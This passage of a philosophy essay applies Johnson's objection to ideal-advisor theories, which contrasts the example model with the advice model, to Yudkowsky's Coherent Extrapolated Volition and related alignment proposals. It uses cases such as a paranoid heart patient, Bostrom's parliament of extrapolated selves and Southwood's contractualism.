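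A defender of the advice model might accept that advice. Smith distinguishes objective reasons, which depend on what A's options would actually bring about, from subjective ones, which take account of her expectations. In these terms, A has most objective reason to take the risky option and most subjective reason to test. Sobel similarly distinguishes what a person has reason to do from what it is rational for her to do given her information. The distinction is sensible, and if A later learned how the risky option would have turned out, she might well say she had a reason to take it. But relying on the distinction weakens the case for the advice model, because the need for information was one of the standard arguments for preferring that model. A defender of the example model could equally say that A's reason to test is merely subjective.

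The advice model gives A an objective reason to test only if it counts what she would otherwise do as part of her circumstances. Whether she has that reason then depends on her temperament. A cautious person who would otherwise take the safe option should test, while a reckless person who would otherwise take the risky option should not, even though both have the same information and choices.

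## What the objection means for AI built to follow extrapolated wishes

Some AI researchers have proposed machines that act on people's idealized wishes. For such a machine, the difference between the example model and the advice model would matter in practice. The best-known proposal, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), concerns the goal of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

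Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Someone who knows that the diamond is in box B does not really help Fred by giving him box A. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting "volition".

The proposal applies this to all living humans, and involves much larger changes than supplying one missing fact. The AI would model each person's mind in enough detail to predict what she would want if she knew more, thought longer, became more like the person she wishes to be, and matured in the company of others. These changes could remove desires as well as correct beliefs. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by this desire once his hatred faded, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

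The AI would next look for wishes that many extrapolated people strongly share. A strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI would leave options open. Yudkowsky calls this process an "initial dynamic". Its main task is to find out what code humanity would want to run, and that code might replace it.

### Wishes for oneself and wishes for us as we are

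The two models give the same answer in Fred's case. If he knew where the diamond was, he would take box B himself, and he would also want the ignorant Fred to get box B. The models give different answers when someone's needs depend on his faults.

Suppose a man with a heart condition refuses his pills because he is paranoid and thinks they are poisoned. He needs the pills, accurate information about them, and treatment for his paranoia. If he were fully informed and fully rational, he would still have a heart condition and want the pills, but he would already know they were safe and would not be paranoid. An AI that gave him only what his idealized self would want for itself would bring the pills without the information or the treatment, so he would still refuse to take them. An AI that gave him what his idealized self would want for him *as he is* would provide all three.

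Only the first AI repeats the example model's error. Johnson wrote about reasons, not AI, so applying his objection here is an inference, but people who compare extrapolated volition with ideal-advisor theories have noted the same difficulty in passing. Their example is someone who needs to look up when a film starts.

Yudkowsky's wording does not always distinguish the two readings. He explains Fred's volition by what Fred himself would choose if he knew more, which sounds like the example model. But he also describes our distant future selves as warning us about things we will regret, as advisors do. He imagines these future selves might value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying it. An AI that simply adopted the tastes of idealized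 people would give us the cheesecake, much as the example model recommends expensive wine to someone who cannot taste the difference.

A later article on the alignment website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is clearer. It describes a superintelligence that would do what existing humans would want *the AI* to do if they knew more, could consider more arguments and understood themselves better. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a similar option, in which an AI does "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed".

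Even this wording leaves a gap, because the heart patient's idealized self could want the AI to help the idealized self, who needs only the pills. Arbital's examples suggest that the wishes should concern the actual person. In one, someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Arbital suggests working out what this person would ask us to do for them after learning that their preferences are circular. The advice model is therefore the better reading of the proposal, but a designer would have to build it in explicitly.

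The proposal also idealizes people less than most philosophers do. On Arbital's account, the extrapolated person knows everything *the AI* knows, and Yudkowsky's AI adds its own knowledge to its model of Fred. This helps the proposal account for reasons to seek information. In the earlier example, if the AI does not know what the risky option will pay, the extrapolated person does not know either, and she may well want someone to run the test. The need for information disappears only when the AI already has it, and then the AI could tell the actual person.

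But people do not always need to be told things. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning about our volitions, would hurt us, because we should work out our own philosophies. Idealized people might lack this reason too, since they have already done the thinking, but they could still want us to do ours.

### A method for finding out what is good

Some writers reply that objections to ideal-advisor theories do less damage to extrapolated volition, because it is a method for finding out what is good for people, not a definition of it. A definition has to be right in every possible case, so one contrived example, like Emma's pill, may refute it. The method can sometimes fail and still be useful, as long as it is accurate enough for the AI to work out what kind of superintelligence people would be glad to have.

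These writers mainly had in mind four objections that Sobel raised in 1994, which are different from Johnson's. Sobel doubted that a fully informed self could reach a single, reliable verdict at all:

- A person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible idealized selves, and they may disagree.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one may bias her judgement of the next. She would therefore have to live each life in turn, with her memory of the others erased. When all the memories came back, her outlook might be so different that she could no longer judge those lives properly.
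- The same process might drive her insane.
- After experiencing a perfect existence, she might decide that her actual self would be better off dead, as someone might think about living with severe brain damage.

The proposed answer is a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate several versions of the person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and these versions would vote and trade. This would let the AI combine their conflicting views without any member having to live every possible life and forget each one. The parliament does not clearly answer the last objection. It also raises new problems, since no member can compare all the possible lives, and many members might be mad.

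A parliament does not solve Johnson's problem. Members can outvote a mistake that only some of them make, but every fully rational version of the heart patient lacks his paranoia, so if they vote on what they want for themselves, they will all reject treatment. They could get the right answer by voting on what should happen to the actual man, but that is the advice model. Alternatively, the parliament could include versions of him whose extrapolation stopped early, leaving them somewhat paranoid but able to see that they needed help. This resembles Williams's less idealized deliberator.

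The same problem limits the reply that extrapolated volition is only a method, and that a method can be acceptable despite a few strange counterexamples. An AI that followed the example model would regularly overlook people's needs for explanation, training and treatment, because these needs arise from the faults that idealization removes.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means, not just as a method. It compares moral questions to counting sand on a beach. A superintelligence could tell you how many grains there are by telling you how many you would count if you knew everything it knew and thought very quickly. This works because learning about a beach does not change the amount of sand on it. But learning something does remove the need to find it out, just as looking at the shy chameleon changes its colour.

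Arbital does address a related problem, which is that people might change what is right by changing themselves. If a pill would make you want to murder people, taking it would not make murder right, because "right" refers to the result of extrapolating your mind as it is now, not as it would be after the pill. But this does not help the heart patient, because the extrapolation starts from his actual mind and removes the paranoia along the way.

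### Does it matter whether the person would be moved?

Johnson's other complaint, that the advice model can give people reasons that could never move them to act, has much less force here. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain what she does, but Yudkowsky wants to know what an AI should do. The AI can arrange help for the heart patient even if the fact that he is paranoid could never move him to seek it.

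Arbital calls extrapolated volition externalist. It rejects a stronger internalism than Williams's, one on which a valid moral argument must persuade any mind that makes no mistake. Its counterexample is an AI that wants only to make paperclips, which no moral argument would persuade, though it need not be making any mistake. But the proposal also loses little by giving up Williams's weaker requirement, since it was never meant to explain human action.

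Motivation still matters in practice, because someone has to persuade the man to take his pills or force him. Yudkowsky measures the "distance" of an extrapolation partly by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people helping their friends should stay within what the friends would readily agree to, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. He allows that an AI might go further. One might want it to in the heart patient's case, since he would not readily agree that he is paranoid. But an AI that may override him needs to be right about what he would want, so confusing the two models would be more dangerous.

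Other proposals depend less on what idealized people would want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses Yudkowsky's idea as a forerunner, but does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. It aims instead to support flourishing throughout the making and use of AI. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They consider asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They think this improves on ordinary feedback, but that people's existing beliefs can still distort the answers.

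On Kazeev and Phan's approach, the AI could not humour the heart patient by agreeing that his pills are poisoned. They would judge its help by clinical outcomes, and the user's goal would determine which outcome counts. If the man wants to live, competent help includes treating his paranoia, whether or not his idealized self would need treatment. The approach is less helpful if his paranoia has also changed his goals, so that he most wants to avoid doctors.

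### Agreements among idealized people

Yudkowsky's proposal draws on everyone's extrapolated wishes, so other people's wishes could support helping someone whose own would not. He worries that infants or people with Alzheimer's disease, if extrapolated alone, might lack the moral and social complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue.

A proposal for AI to follow a group's extrapolated wishes has to specify how the idealized people make decisions together. This matters especially if the proposal relies on agreement, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) does when it recommends mutual agreement as the basis for the norms that AI systems follow. The agreement need not be among *idealized* people, but if it is, the proposal faces a problem that Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, discusses for contractualism, the view that morality depends on some specially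 privileged agreement.

On Southwood's own theory, an act is wrong if perfectly rational deliberators would agree to live by a code that forbids it. They would probably agree to settle disputes by long, inclusive and perfectly rational discussion. Actual people often have no time for this, and if they tried, the loudest people might get their way. The theory therefore seems to require something of us that makes sense only for the deliberators. Suikkanen had proposed a different counterexample, in which perfect deliberators would not bother to forbid bribery or blackmail because none of them would do either. Southwood finds this one less convincing, since a rule can express what people value even when nobody is tempted to break it.

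An obvious repair, following the advice model, is to let the deliberators agree on a code for *us*. But Southwood points out that an agreement is a joint decision, and people can decide only how they themselves will live. An idealized squash player can want his actual self to leave the court, but he cannot make that decision for him. Southwood's solution is for the deliberators to decide conditionally, as someone might decide to take ibuprofen on Saturday night if they drink too much. The deliberators agree on how to live insofar as their characteristics and circumstances are like ours.

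This risks the opposite error, which Southwood calls the *concessional fallacy*, where the theory gives the wrong answer because it concedes too much to people's faults. Suppose that affluent people ought to give n% of their income to those in dire need, but hardly any of them do. If the deliberators know this, it seems odd for them to agree to give n% in circumstances like ours. They might settle for a smaller share, and the theory would then imply that affluent people need to give only that much.

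Southwood replies that people who will not give n% now might still give it if they had agreed to live by a rule requiring it. Agreeing to live by a rule includes making it one's own, which normally means trying to follow it. If people would fail even then, Southwood thinks the only plausible explanation is that they are unable to give that much, in which case they have no obligation to. The code can also contain rules about what to do after breaking another rule. For example, someone who shouts at his spouse should apologize, but the apology does not make the shouting permissible.

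This reply is persuasive for people who could do better if they agreed to, though it depends on a sharp line between being unable to do something and being unwilling to. Yudkowsky's original proposal may not need this reply, because it is based on wishes that people share, and an idealized person can want her actual self to give n% even if she knows she won't. A version in which idealized people negotiate a code for humanity would need something like Southwood's conditional agreement. Otherwise, they might choose rules that only idealized people could follow.
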